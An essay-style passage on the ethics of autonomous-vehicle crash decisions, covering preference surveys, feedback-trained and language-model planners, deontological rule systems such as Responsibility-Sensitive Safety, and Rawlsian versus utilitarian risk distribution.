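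People's wants for themselves can also be unreliable. In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Jon Elster discussed the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. A cyclist who has ridden for years in heavy traffic may say she doesn't mind cars passing half a metre away, because minding would make it impossible to ride. A vehicle that learned from her answer would pass her closely even once it could give her more room. Awad and colleagues found a related pattern across countries, with respondents distinguishing more between high- and low-status characters where incomes were more unequal. They suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, but don't claim to have established the cause.

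Harsanyi proposed counting the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. This resolves the cyclist's case if better information would change her answer. But nobody can observe such preferences directly, so designers would have to estimate hers and could easily substitute their own judgement for hers.

The form of the questions matters as well. In *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, Rhim, Lee and colleagues (2021) object that trolley-style surveys leave out responsibility and other relevant factors, much as Nyholm and Smids objected to trolley cases. They reproduce a fuller scenario from an earlier study, in which a small car suddenly moves into the path of a truck. The truck driver can hit the car, which would kill the car's driver and leave the truck driver with a minor injury, or leave the road and hit a utility pole,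 which would seriously injure the truck driver but no one else. Respondents have to weigh an injury against a death and also consider who caused the danger. Rhim and colleagues warn against assuming that designers can learn acceptable behaviour from existing data, since there have been too few crashes and the public debate is still open.

A survey can be useful even if it doesn't settle what is right. Awad and colleagues argue that citizens who reject a policy may refuse to buy the vehicles or tolerate them on the road, so regulators need to know what will cause outrage. They also say that policymakers should not treat their data as decisive, partly because the respondents chose to take part and may not represent their countries. The case for public consultation is stronger than that for computing a policy from survey responses, because people in a consultation can hear objections and change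 their minds.

### Learning from human feedback

The voting system starts from people's choices between fixed pairs of outcomes. Engineers can also train a vehicle's software directly on people's reactions to its behaviour, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two examples of behaviour and say which is better. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and a second network learns to act in ways the reward model scores highly.

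In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this method to emergencies in which braking cannot prevent a collision. Their software can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, each described by 40 numbers such as the vehicle's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction, and set aside 40 scenarios for testing. Two college raters with no formal training in ethics compared pairs of manoeuvres. The training signal was 70% learned reward and 30% fixed safety terms.

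The researchers then checked how often the trained software chose the manoeuvre with the fewest pedestrian casualties. Software trained with human feedback did so in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When they removed the feedback and trained the software directly on a reward from the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first comes from the test scenarios and the second is the highest point on a training curve. With only 40 test scenarios, the 42.5% also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

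Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, and that the software learned this preference. Their own results suggest a fault in the training instead. Swerving left minimised casualties in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the software trained on feedback never chose it, although it did choose to swerve right. A dislike of redirecting harm would discourage swerves in both directions. The researchers also report that the reward model kept giving high scores while performance by the casualty standard declined. They attribute this to overfitting, which means that the model had learned noise in the raters' answers.

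Even if the software had learned the raters' preferences perfectly, it would have learned the preferences of only two people. The paper acknowledges that two raters are too few to distinguish a widespread human tendency from one person's habits. The raters also judged from outside the vehicle. Bonnefon's participants were in the same position when they praised self-sacrificing cars, and they became much less enthusiastic when they imagined buying one.

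An act utilitarian would regard the experiment's 42.5% as a failure, because the software often chose paths with more casualties. A preference utilitarian would first ask what the affected people wanted. If they were well informed and really preferred a vehicle that sometimes accepts more casualties, software that followed their preferences would succeed by that standard.

### Language models as moral judges

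Large language models learn from human writing, so they might absorb people's moral preferences without a survey. Some researchers already use them as planners in simulations. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model receives a description of the surrounding traffic once a second and selects whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The researchers guided it with ten principles from Confucian classics, including benevolence and moderation, which they attached to 135 example driving cases. The model completed 93% of its 30-second runs without a collision in the lightest traffic and 72% in the heaviest. It did better than three rival systems but was far from safe enough for a road, and the tests did not include any crash dilemmas.

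Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested models on the dilemmas themselves. He gave 75 model configurations, with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios each. For each model he estimated the influence of the same nine factors, then measured how far the resulting list of nine numbers was from the human average. Larger models were generally closer to it:

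distance from the human average ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.10

A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance from the human average by about 21%. At that rate, a model would have to be roughly a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the average, especially among the smaller models. The sizes used for proprietary models were published estimates, because the companies do not disclose the actual figures.

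Takemoto describes closeness to the human average as better alignment and as a capability for moral judgement. This is too generous, because the average comes from the Moral Machine's self-selected respondents and includes their preference for people of high status. A model that matched the average exactly would share that preference, and it would match no actual country, given how much the Eastern and Southern clusters differ. Still, the result suggests that large models can reproduce the pattern of human answers fairly well, which could make them an inexpensive way to predict how people will react to a policy.

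A vehicle's judgements would also need to stay the same when nothing morally relevant has changed. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used everyday moral scenes, rather than traffic, to test 23 models that take both images and text. Misleading hints or repeated disagreement from a user reversed an average of 40.3% of the models' moral judgements.

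## What would a vehicle bound by duties do?

A vehicle that adds up preferences will endanger a bystander if enough people want it to, and a vehicle that minimises expected deaths will do so whenever that lowers the total. Deontologists object to both. Deontology contains at least four separate ideas, though engineering papers often treat it as a single position attributed to Kant. On the two-way street, these ideas do not all lead to the same path.

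### Four ideas in deontology

Kant's universal-law test asks whether everyone could act on the same maxim, meaning a plan of action together with the reasons for it. Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so his plan would no longer work. The test does little to decide what the vehicle should do in the emergency, because a plan to mount the pavement when that lowers the expected number of deaths would still work if every vehicle followed it, and so would a plan to brake. Kant also asked whether a person could want to live in a world where everyone followed the maxim. Anyone might one day be the pedestrian or the bystander, and so has reasons for and against both plans.

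Kant's ban on treating people merely as means forbids some ways of using people, but it doesn't cover every way of harming them. Foot's surgeon violates it because he needs the patient's organs. The vehicle that mounts the pavement harms the bystander without using her, since the manoeuvre would work even better if she weren't there. A vehicle with failed brakes would violate the ban if it steered into a crowd to slow itself down, but a vehicle's manoeuvres rarely depend on hitting someone.

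Many deontologists also think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. But this distinction does not favour braking over swerving if the braking vehicle still runs the pedestrian over, because most people would call that killing, not merely allowing the pedestrian to die. Foot made the same observation about the trolley's driver, who kills someone whichever way he steers, and concluded that he should do as little injury as possible. By her reasoning, the vehicle should swerve onto the pavement, even though it would kill the bystander.

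The duty of care requires every driver to take reasonable care not to harm anyone on or near the road. The vehicle can no longer avoid endangering the pedestrian, so the most it can do for her is brake hard. The oncoming driver and the bystander are still safe, and steering at either would be a new breach. On a strict reading, the duty of care forbids shifting danger onto uninvolved people, so the vehicle must brake in its lane. This results in 0.17 more expected deaths than mounting the pavement.

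| Idea | Paths it rules out | Result on the two-way street |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on plans that everyone could follow | None clearly | Undecided |
| Never use a person merely as a means | None | Undecided |
| Do no harm, or the least possible if harm is unavoidable | Braking, crossing | Mount the pavement |
| Do not shift danger onto uninvolved people | Crossing, mounting the pavement | Brake in lane |

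### Why "never change course" is not Kant's view

Pickering and Burnham's "Kant" algorithm keeps the vehicle on its course whatever lies ahead. Kant's writings don't support this rule, because his tests assess the reasons for an action and "keep straight" describes only a movement. A designer might program a vehicle to stay in its lane to protect people who are not yet in danger, or to save money on steering software, and Kant would judge those two plans differently.

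Kant also thought that people could do wrong by failing to act, as in his example of a prosperous man who decides never to help anyone in need. Yet Pickering and Burnham's "Kant" vehicle drives into the barrier even when nobody is in the escape path. No Kantian duty forbids steering into empty space, and the duty to help others counts in favour of it.

The closest support in Kant for a vehicle that stays on course is probably his 1797 essay, which argues that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. The essay shows that Kant would not break a duty to get a better result. But that duty is truthfulness, and he never suggested a similar duty to continue in a straight line. The meaning of "Kantian" also varies across papers, since the Kantian setting in the Sheffield proposal would send the vehicle into the oncoming lane.

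### Testing a plan by supposing that everyone follows it

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, stated a version of the universal-law test in formal logic. (This is John Hooker, not the Hooker who defends rule-consequentialism.) An action plan links an agent's reasons C to an action A. A plan passes the test if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

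The arrow means that the agent regards the reasons as justifying the action. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while her own reasons still held. For software, the agent is the designer.

One of their examples is an ambulance whose designer wants it to use its siren on every trip so that it arrives sooner. If all ambulances did this, drivers might ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. The plan would then fail the test. A similar argument applies to a vehicle that skips a queue and cuts in at the front because other drivers leave gaps, since drivers would close the gaps if everyone did it.

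A plan passes the generalisation test if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone adopted it, whereas a rule utilitarian asks whether everyone adopting it would do more harm than good. Speeding to arrive sooner could pass the generalisation test, since everyone might still arrive sooner, even if many more people died.

In this method, surveys can help establish whether drivers would ignore sirens, but not whether a plan is right. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes this combination as a hybrid that takes its principles from ethical analysis and its facts from observation.

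Kim and colleagues add a second test, for respecting autonomy. An agent must not adopt a plan that she is rationally bound to think incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person gives informed consent. In their example, a pedestrian runs in front of a fast car while another car follows closely behind. Failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so it is incompatible with nearly all of her plans. Braking might or might not cause a crash behind, so it is compatible with the other driver's plans, and the car must therefore brake.

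The verdict is sensible, but the test permits any action that leaves some chance of avoiding harm. Braking would pass even if a crash behind were 99% likely. On the two-way street, all three paths pass because each leaves everybody some chance of escaping unhurt. Kim and colleagues' third condition is to choose the option with the greatest expected utility from those that meet the first two. If utility depends only on deaths, the vehicle mounts the pavement, as the act-utilitarian vehicle did. Their paper leaves out some refinements, including one for people who consent to a risk, but the formula would need some measure of probability to protect the bystander.

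The result also depends on how the reasons are worded. If a designer may describe them as narrowly as she likes, almost any plan passes, because few other agents will share them. Kim and colleagues therefore require the most general set of reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. A designer can follow this requirement for a written policy, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network trained on recorded driving, which contains no list of reasons.

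### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Engineers have a more direct way to build duties into a planner. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, match consequentialism to the cost function and deontology to constraints. Their basic cost function penalises a vehicle for straying from its path and for steering abruptly:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

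Here e is the distance from the desired path at each sampled time, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. A designer could add a term that makes hitting a pedestrian a million times worse than a sharp turn. Gerdes and Thornton prefer a constraint, partly because very large weights can make the calculation unstable and the steering erratic. They also think that some goals should never be traded off against each other, and that no gain in smoothness should count towards justifying a collision.

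When every path breaks a constraint, the usual engineering remedy is a slack variable, which lets the planner violate the constraint by some amount for a very high penalty:

total cost = J + Σ (penalty for each constraint × amount of violation)

Gerdes and Thornton's hierarchy gives the highest penalty to hitting pedestrians and cyclists, so on the two-way street the vehicle crosses into the oncoming lane. The total risk to people on foot is then 0.05, compared with 0.22 if it steers onto the pavement and 0.40 if it brakes. This result is odd because the vehicle steers at the oncoming driver, who is just as uninvolved as the bystander.

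Many deontologists would say that this method is no longer duty-based. They believe that an agent may not violate one person's rights to prevent a greater number of violations, whereas slack variables treat violations as quantities to minimise. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that their vehicle follows rules only until it reaches a dilemma and then draws on consequentialism. With penalties of 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for hitting a car, it would hit one pedestrian rather than 11 cars. But a vehicle must still choose when every path involves a violation, and Foot also recommended causing the least injury in such cases. The dispute is about whether hitting an uninvolved person should be among the options compared.

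Constraints also cause problems in ordinary traffic. In one of Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, an obstacle blocks the lane of a two-lane road with a shoulder. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the vehicle stops and stays there, leaving other drivers with a bigger obstacle. If crossing the centre line carries only a low penalty, the vehicle passes on the left when no traffic is coming. If the other lane is too dangerous, the designer can let the vehicle use the shoulder instead.

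Thornton, Gerdes and two colleagues also published the approach in an engineering journal in 2017. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), Thornton tested design choices with an automated vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. She used virtue ethics, which is about good character rather than rules or results, to help decide how much weight to give to following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic laws.

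### Ranking the duties

In a rulebook, no number of violations of lower-ranked rules can outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked one, so the case of the 11 cars does not arise. In the rulebook of Censi and colleagues, one outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule.

Two rules illustrate this on the two-way street. The first measures the risk to uninvolved people, which is 0 for braking, 0.12 for crossing and 0.20 for the pavement. The second measures the risk to the pedestrian who stepped out, which is 0.40, 0.05 and 0.02 respectively. The vehicle brakes if the first rule ranks higher and mounts the pavement if the second does. If the designers leave the rules unranked, each path is better than any other on one rule and worse on the other, so the rules don't determine which path to take.

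The formalism therefore records a moral decision that people still have to make, but it makes that decision easy to inspect. Censi and colleagues also worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints, so engineers can extend it without undoing earlier commitments.

A strict ranking also gives tiny violations too much weight. If crossing exposed the oncoming driver to a one-in-a-million risk of death, the vehicle would still brake and leave the pedestrian with a 40% chance of dying. Designers can avoid this by ignoring violations below some threshold, but they then have to justify the threshold, which is a problem for any theory that makes duties absolute.

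### The duty of care as a distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed the best-known set of duties for self-driving vehicles, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They present it as an interpretation of the legal duty of care. It has five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way instead of taking it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

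The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

The formula subtracts the front car's shortest stopping distance from the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time, b_r is the least it will then brake, and b_f is the hardest the front car might brake.

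Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the acceleration is 3 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at no more than 8. Then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25.0 ≈ 43 metres

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake at the stated minimum rate after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does so will never hit the car in front, provided the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), one of the later attempts to check the model with software, describes a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the longitudinal rules prevent collisions.

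Mobileye argues for a proof because test driving can't establish a high enough level of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. They want a rate 1,000 times lower, and they estimate that demonstrating it would take 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every change to the planning software. A proof avoids the need for this testing of planning decisions, but it doesn't show whether its assumptions hold on a real road.

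Much of the ethics is in those assumptions. If the designer assumes the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap falls to about 35 metres, but a driver who brakes harder may cause a crash. With no limit on how hard the front car might brake, the gap rises to 68 metres, the same as for a stationary car ahead. If the rear car must also brake at 8 m/s², matching the front car's assumed maximum, it needs only 14 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what drivers may reasonably assume about each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the model in a logic of obligation and permission, in which a car must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively. The boundary between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts.

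The model prevents duties from conflicting. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on the vehicle's acceleration, and the vehicle satisfies all the limits by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered what would happen if a car also had a duty to speed up when someone approached fast from behind. A car with a braking driver ahead and a fast one behind would then have incompatible duties to brake and to speed up. In their model, the rear driver is responsible for keeping the distance, so the car in the middle brakes. Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion by logic.

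On the two-way street, the fifth rule does not permit a swerve that would cause another accident, so the vehicle brakes. The rule about limited visibility may do more good, because it requires the vehicle to slow down where someone could step out. Goodall's objection to relying on blame also applies here, namely that an absence of liability is not the same as ethical behaviour and that a vehicle should protect people who are at fault too. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety partly meets this objection by requiring the vehicle to compensate for others' reasonable mistakes, but under its rules a death is acceptable if the vehicle kept every rule.

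### The exceptional-driving principles

D'Amato, Dancel, Gerdes and colleagues (2022) wrote duties for situations where a vehicle can't satisfy every rule, in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. They treat driving as a social contract, under which a vehicle must meet the duty of care it owes to each road user but has no obligation to produce the best outcome for society. On this view, it may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.

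A vehicle must obey explicit traffic rules. It may break one only if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no legal manoeuvre would suffice, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else. Where a rule requires judgement, the vehicle may choose whatever helps traffic move without unreasonable risk.

To turn this into software, D'Amato and colleagues draw three boundaries around the vehicle. The outermost is for passenger comfort. The middle one marks the smallest distance from another person or object that satisfies the duty of care, and the innermost marks an imminent collision. The size of each boundary can vary with speed, weather and who is nearby. When the planner predicts a collision, it looks for a path in this order:

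1. Avoid the collision, keep the duty-of-care distance from everyone and obey the traffic code.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but keep the distance only from people not yet involved.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking the code, without coming too close to anyone else, and finish in a legal or safe position.
4. Brake and steer as hard as necessary to lessen the collision, still without involving anyone else.

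D'Amato and colleagues apply these steps to a case where a pedestrian suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the vehicle crosses the line and returns. If a car is coming, it brakes as hard as it can in its own lane. The vehicle would also brake on the two-way street with an oncoming car and an occupied pavement. If the pavement were empty, the third step could allow the vehicle to move onto it, which a "never change course" rule would forbid.

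Under Gerdes's earlier hierarchy, from 2016, the vehicle protects people according to whether they are on foot or in a car, rather than whether they are already involved in the danger, as in the 2022 principles. The newer protection is closer to what deontologists usually mean by a right, because a benefit to someone else can't cancel it.

The philosophical support for this approach is less secure than D'Amato and colleagues suggest. They cite Judith Jarvis Thomson for the view that rights take priority over utility. But in the same 1985 paper, Thomson argued that a bystander may turn the trolley towards one person to save five, because he diverts an existing threat by means that violate nobody's rights. A swerving vehicle also diverts an existing threat, so someone who accepts Thomson's argument could permit the swerve in some cases, especially if many lives were at stake. D'Amato and colleagues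 also say that their principles prevent vehicles from using people as means, but a vehicle that swerved into a bystander would not be using her, so it is the duty of care that protects her.

The size of the middle boundary can determine whether the vehicle hits a pedestrian. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a separate formula for cars driving towards each other. If both are travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and brake at 4 m/s², with the other values as before, the safe distance is about 75 metres. If an oncoming car is 70 metres away and the vehicle needs 1.5 seconds to get around a pedestrian and back into its lane, the two cars would approach each other by 42 metres in that time, leaving a gap of 28 metres. A boundary of 75 metres would forbid this swerve, and the vehicle would hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues make the same general point and argue for a smaller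 boundary, based on what the vehicle can physically do and what others can reasonably expect.

### Conflicts that remain

The principles exclude uninvolved people from the choice, but they do not rank those already involved. If two cyclists swerve in front of the vehicle from opposite sides and the vehicle can miss only one, it breaches its duty whatever it does. Kant denied that duties could conflict. He thought that only the grounds for them could, and that the stronger ground should prevail, but he gave no method for measuring their strength.

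In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross argued that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and must judge which matters most in each case. Goodall describes W.D., a program from the team behind Jeremy, which used test cases scored by experts to learn how to balance such duties. This method always produces an answer, but the answer depends on who the experts are. Discussing a related program, Kim and colleagues point out that ethicists often disagree and that their intuitions differ little from other people's.

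A strict duty of care can also demand too much of the person in danger. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however mild, to avoid comparing injuries. Suppose a vehicle can save a pedestrian only by passing so close to an occupied parked car that it might scrape the car's door. The planner would have to stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian. They accept that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome, but argue that the principles keep a crash from involving more people, and that the public may trust vehicles more if nobody is calculating what each person is worth.

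Some deontologists would allow an exception when the harm to the uninvolved person is trivial or the number of lives at stake is very large. This is more plausible than an absolute rule, but the planner would again have to predict and compare injuries, which D'Amato and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Everyday conflicts are usually between a traffic rule and convenience. In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton suggested treating traffic laws as costs, because human drivers weigh them against other goals and a vehicle that never did so would hold up traffic. Gerdes later took a stricter view, saying in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that a vehicle should break the law only when it must to avoid a collision. The 2022 paper says developers who dislike a rule should take it up with regulators. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous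 Everyday Scenarios* (2025) is more permissive. Based on interviews with experts, it proposes a framework that puts safety first but permits limited, justified departures from the rules when strict obedience would undermine other important values.

The stricter view makes it easier to hold companies to account, because a fleet that follows the law will change its behavior when lawmakers change the law. If each company sets its own penalty for speeding, nobody outside the company may know how much time a vehicle must save to justify breaking the limit.

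### Rules taken literally

Goodall's best example of a rule that misfires is the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. In the example, a vehicle is about to crash, and hard braking would give its passengers whiplash. If the vehicle applies the ban on injury literally, it might not brake, and the passengers would suffer a much worse crash. The clause about doing nothing doesn't help, because the vehicle then violates the law whether it brakes or not.

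Gerdes and Thornton replace "injure" with "collide with" in the rule. The new wording clearly supports braking, and the software only has to recognise objects and predict their paths. The simpler rule sometimes gives a worse result, because the planner no longer considers the severity of injuries. They think society might accept these worse results in rare crashes in exchange for clear rules.

Even a precise rule can blame the wrong driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first tried making the rear driver responsible for any rear-end collision. They then imagined two cars driving slowly up a hill, where the front car rolls backwards into the one behind. By common sense, the front driver is at fault, so they rewrote the definition. Designers usually repair literal rules this way, but they have to think of the problem case first.

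Rules can also be too strict. Goodall borrows an example from Patrick Lin in which a fallen branch blocks the lane. A sensible driver would cross the double yellow line when the road was clear, but a vehicle that never crossed the line would wait until someone removed the branch. D'Amato and colleagues reply that the law contains more common sense than the traffic code alone. They cite *Leming v. Texas*, in which a court said that drivers commit no offence by prudently leaving their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. Designers can program that exception, but Goodall doubts that any finite set of rules could cover every such case, and neither a proof nor a court decision resolves that doubt.

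### Whether duties would forbid driving

An absolute duty not to kill is easy to state when outcomes are certain, but every trip carries some chance of killing someone. If the duty forbids any such chance, nobody may drive, not even an ambulance crew. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that a vehicle required to be safe whatever others do would have to stay in the car park, because it could never enter a motorway with cars on all sides.

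One response is to forbid only risks above some limit, but small risks add up. A million vehicles that each drive for an hour a day would have about 365 fatal accidents a year at Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' figure for human drivers, one per million hours. No single trip comes near a reasonable limit, yet the designer can be practically certain that the fleet will kill people. Even at one per billion hours, there would be a fatal accident about every three years. Whether a journey exceeds a per-trip limit also depends on whether the designer counts it as one trip or ten.

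Radiation protection avoids this last problem by limiting each person's total exposure. Goodall reports that, according to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, radiation rules combine three ideas: the exposure must be justified, the total harm should be as low as practicable, and no individual may receive more than a set dose. Traffic engineers could cap the yearly risk that a fleet imposes on any one person, though that risk would be hard to measure for someone who walks past thousands of vehicles.

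Hansson answers the general problem by arguing that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The system has to benefit her in particular, so a large benefit to everyone else is not enough. Ordinary driving can meet this condition. A pedestrian faces some danger from other people's vehicles, but she also benefits from buses, deliveries and ambulances, and she may impose similar risks when she drives.

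This approach replaces an impossible duty to impose no risk with one that designers can meet, but it does not always favour braking. Someone who is equally likely to be the pedestrian or the bystander on the two-way street has an average risk of 0.20 if vehicles brake and 0.11 if they swerve onto the pavement. Swerving therefore benefits her, provided it does not cause many more emergencies. Someone who never steps out in front of traffic gains nothing from swerving, and her risk as a bystander rises from 0 to 0.20.

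## What would a just distribution of risk require?

A policy of swerving works to the advantage of only some people on the two-way street, so it meets Hansson's condition for them and not for the others. The aim of a theory of justice is to find terms that all of them could accept. The usual method in the debate on vehicles is to ask what rule people would agree to if none of them knew which person in the emergency they would be.

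### An agreement based on self-interest

Gogoll and Müller, who favour a single mandatory ethics setting, think self-interest alone can lead people to agree on minimising harm. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* sets out their argument in two stages. In the first, they imagine each buyer choosing between a vehicle that protects its own passengers above all and one that minimises harm to everyone.

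In this example with invented numbers, two cars get into two conflicts, and each car controls the outcome of one. A protective car gives its own passenger a 0.01 risk of death and the other car's passenger a 0.10 risk. A harm-minimising car gives its own passenger a 0.03 risk and the other car's passenger a 0.02 risk. The table shows the sum of one passenger's risks across both conflicts.

| Her car's setting | The other car minimises harm | The other car is protective |
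|---|---|---|
| Protective | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Harm-minimising | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The protective setting lowers a buyer's risk by 0.02 whatever the other buyer chooses, so a self-interested buyer picks it. When both buyers do this, each faces a risk of 0.11, more than twice the 0.05 they would face if both cars minimised harm. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller add that unselfish buyers end up choosing the protective setting too. Many would accept some danger for the common good, but not if selfish people can exploit them, so they switch as protective cars spread. Even selfish buyers therefore have reason to want a mandatory harm-minimising setting.

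This stage shows that people need a common rule, but it doesn't establish which rule they should choose. A law that made every vehicle brake in its lane could also leave everyone safer than if everyone acted selfishly. The second stage is meant to select harm minimisation. Gogoll and Müller say that people should treat every place in a future accident as equally likely, since nobody knows which one they will occupy. On the two-way street, a person's average risk is then about 0.10 if the vehicle brakes, 0.07 if it crosses into the oncoming lane and 0.06 if it mounts the pavement.

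Real people know more than that about themselves. Suppose someone walks everywhere and is three times as likely to be the bystander as to be any one of the other three. Her risk is about 0.07 if vehicles brake, 0.05 if they cross into the oncoming lane and 0.11 if they mount the pavement, so out of self-interest she would prefer that they cross. Gogoll and Müller assume that people do not in fact know their own odds, so the argument weakens wherever people do. Harsanyi and Rawls avoid this problem by requiring ignorance on moral grounds. They hold that a fair agreement is one that people would reach if they set aside what they know about their own habits and luck.

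### Harsanyi against Rawls

Harsanyi and Rawls both imagine self-interested people choosing without knowing who they are, but they reach different rules. Harsanyi gives each person an equal chance of occupying each of the N places. Her expected utility is then

expected utility = Σ (1/N × utility of each place)

This is the average utility of the group. When the number of people is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest total, so Harsanyi's chooser picks the option a utilitarian would. Rawls thought people in the original position would use maximin instead.

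In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) illustrates the difference with two ways of distributing a good among six people. The first gives everyone 10 units, and the second gives one person 120 units and the rest nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six can expect 10 units from the first and 20 from the second, so Harsanyi's rule selects the second. Maximin selects the first because its worst-off person gets 10 units instead of none.

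Leben accepts that Harsanyi's conclusion follows if the choosers know how many people occupy each place. Rawls denied them this knowledge, placing them behind what Leben calls a "thick" veil of ignorance. A chooser behind this veil knows that somebody will get nothing, but not whether that means five people or five million. She can't work out her chances, so Leben considers maximin the prudent choice. He also defends hiding the numbers, because people who know that only one in 50 of them is paralysed may give little thought to that person's interests, whereas people who have no idea of their chances must take those interests as seriously as their own.

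In Harsanyi's best-known objection to maximin, a person with a dull job is offered a much better one in a distant city, but she has to fly there and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should stay, because the worst outcome of going is death. Rawls thought maximin suited only situations in which people have no reliable probabilities, can secure an acceptable minimum, and might end up with something intolerable if they gamble. He never recommended it for choices like hers.

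An emergency on the road does not meet those conditions, though the choice of a society's basic institutions may. The planner has estimates of the probabilities, however rough. On the two-way street, even the path that maximin selects leaves two people each facing a 0.12 chance of death, which is hardly an acceptable minimum. So someone can accept Rawls's argument about institutions and still reject maximin for vehicles.

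### Leben's algorithm

Leben first proposed maximin for vehicles in a 2017 article. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes the procedure, which needs only each person's probability of survival on each path:

1. Find the lowest survival probability on each path.
2. Choose the path on which this lowest value is highest.
3. If paths tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next-lowest ones.
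4. If no values remain, choose between the tied paths at random.

On the two-way street, the survival probabilities are one minus the risks in the original table.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian | Oncoming driver | Bystander | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Cross into the oncoming lane | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

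The vehicle crosses into the oncoming lane, which causes 0.05 more expected deaths than mounting the pavement but cuts the highest risk anyone faces from 0.20 to 0.12. Many people would find that a reasonable trade-off.

Maximin's result is harder to accept in an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car slows down in its lane, each pedestrian has a 0.05 chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, its passenger has a 0.01 chance. In either case, everyone else has a 0.99 chance. Under maximin, the car hits the pedestrians because 0.05 is higher than 0.01, even though this leads to 3.81 expected deaths, compared with 1.03 if it swerves. If the 0.05 and the 0.01 changed places, the car would swerve. Whether four people are likely to die or one therefore depends on a difference of 0.04 between two survival probabilities, which is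 smaller than the error in most injury predictions.

Leben later changed how the algorithm breaks ties. The version in the article removes every value tied for lowest, while the version in the book removes only one from each path. Suppose three people get 1, 2 and 2 units on one path and 1, 1 and 2 on another. If the algorithm removes all the 1s, only 2s are left and it tosses a coin, although the first path is better for one person and worse for nobody. If it removes a single 1 from each path, it picks the first. The revised version, known as leximin, also saves five people rather than one when all six would otherwise face the same risk, a case in which the earlier version would choose at random.

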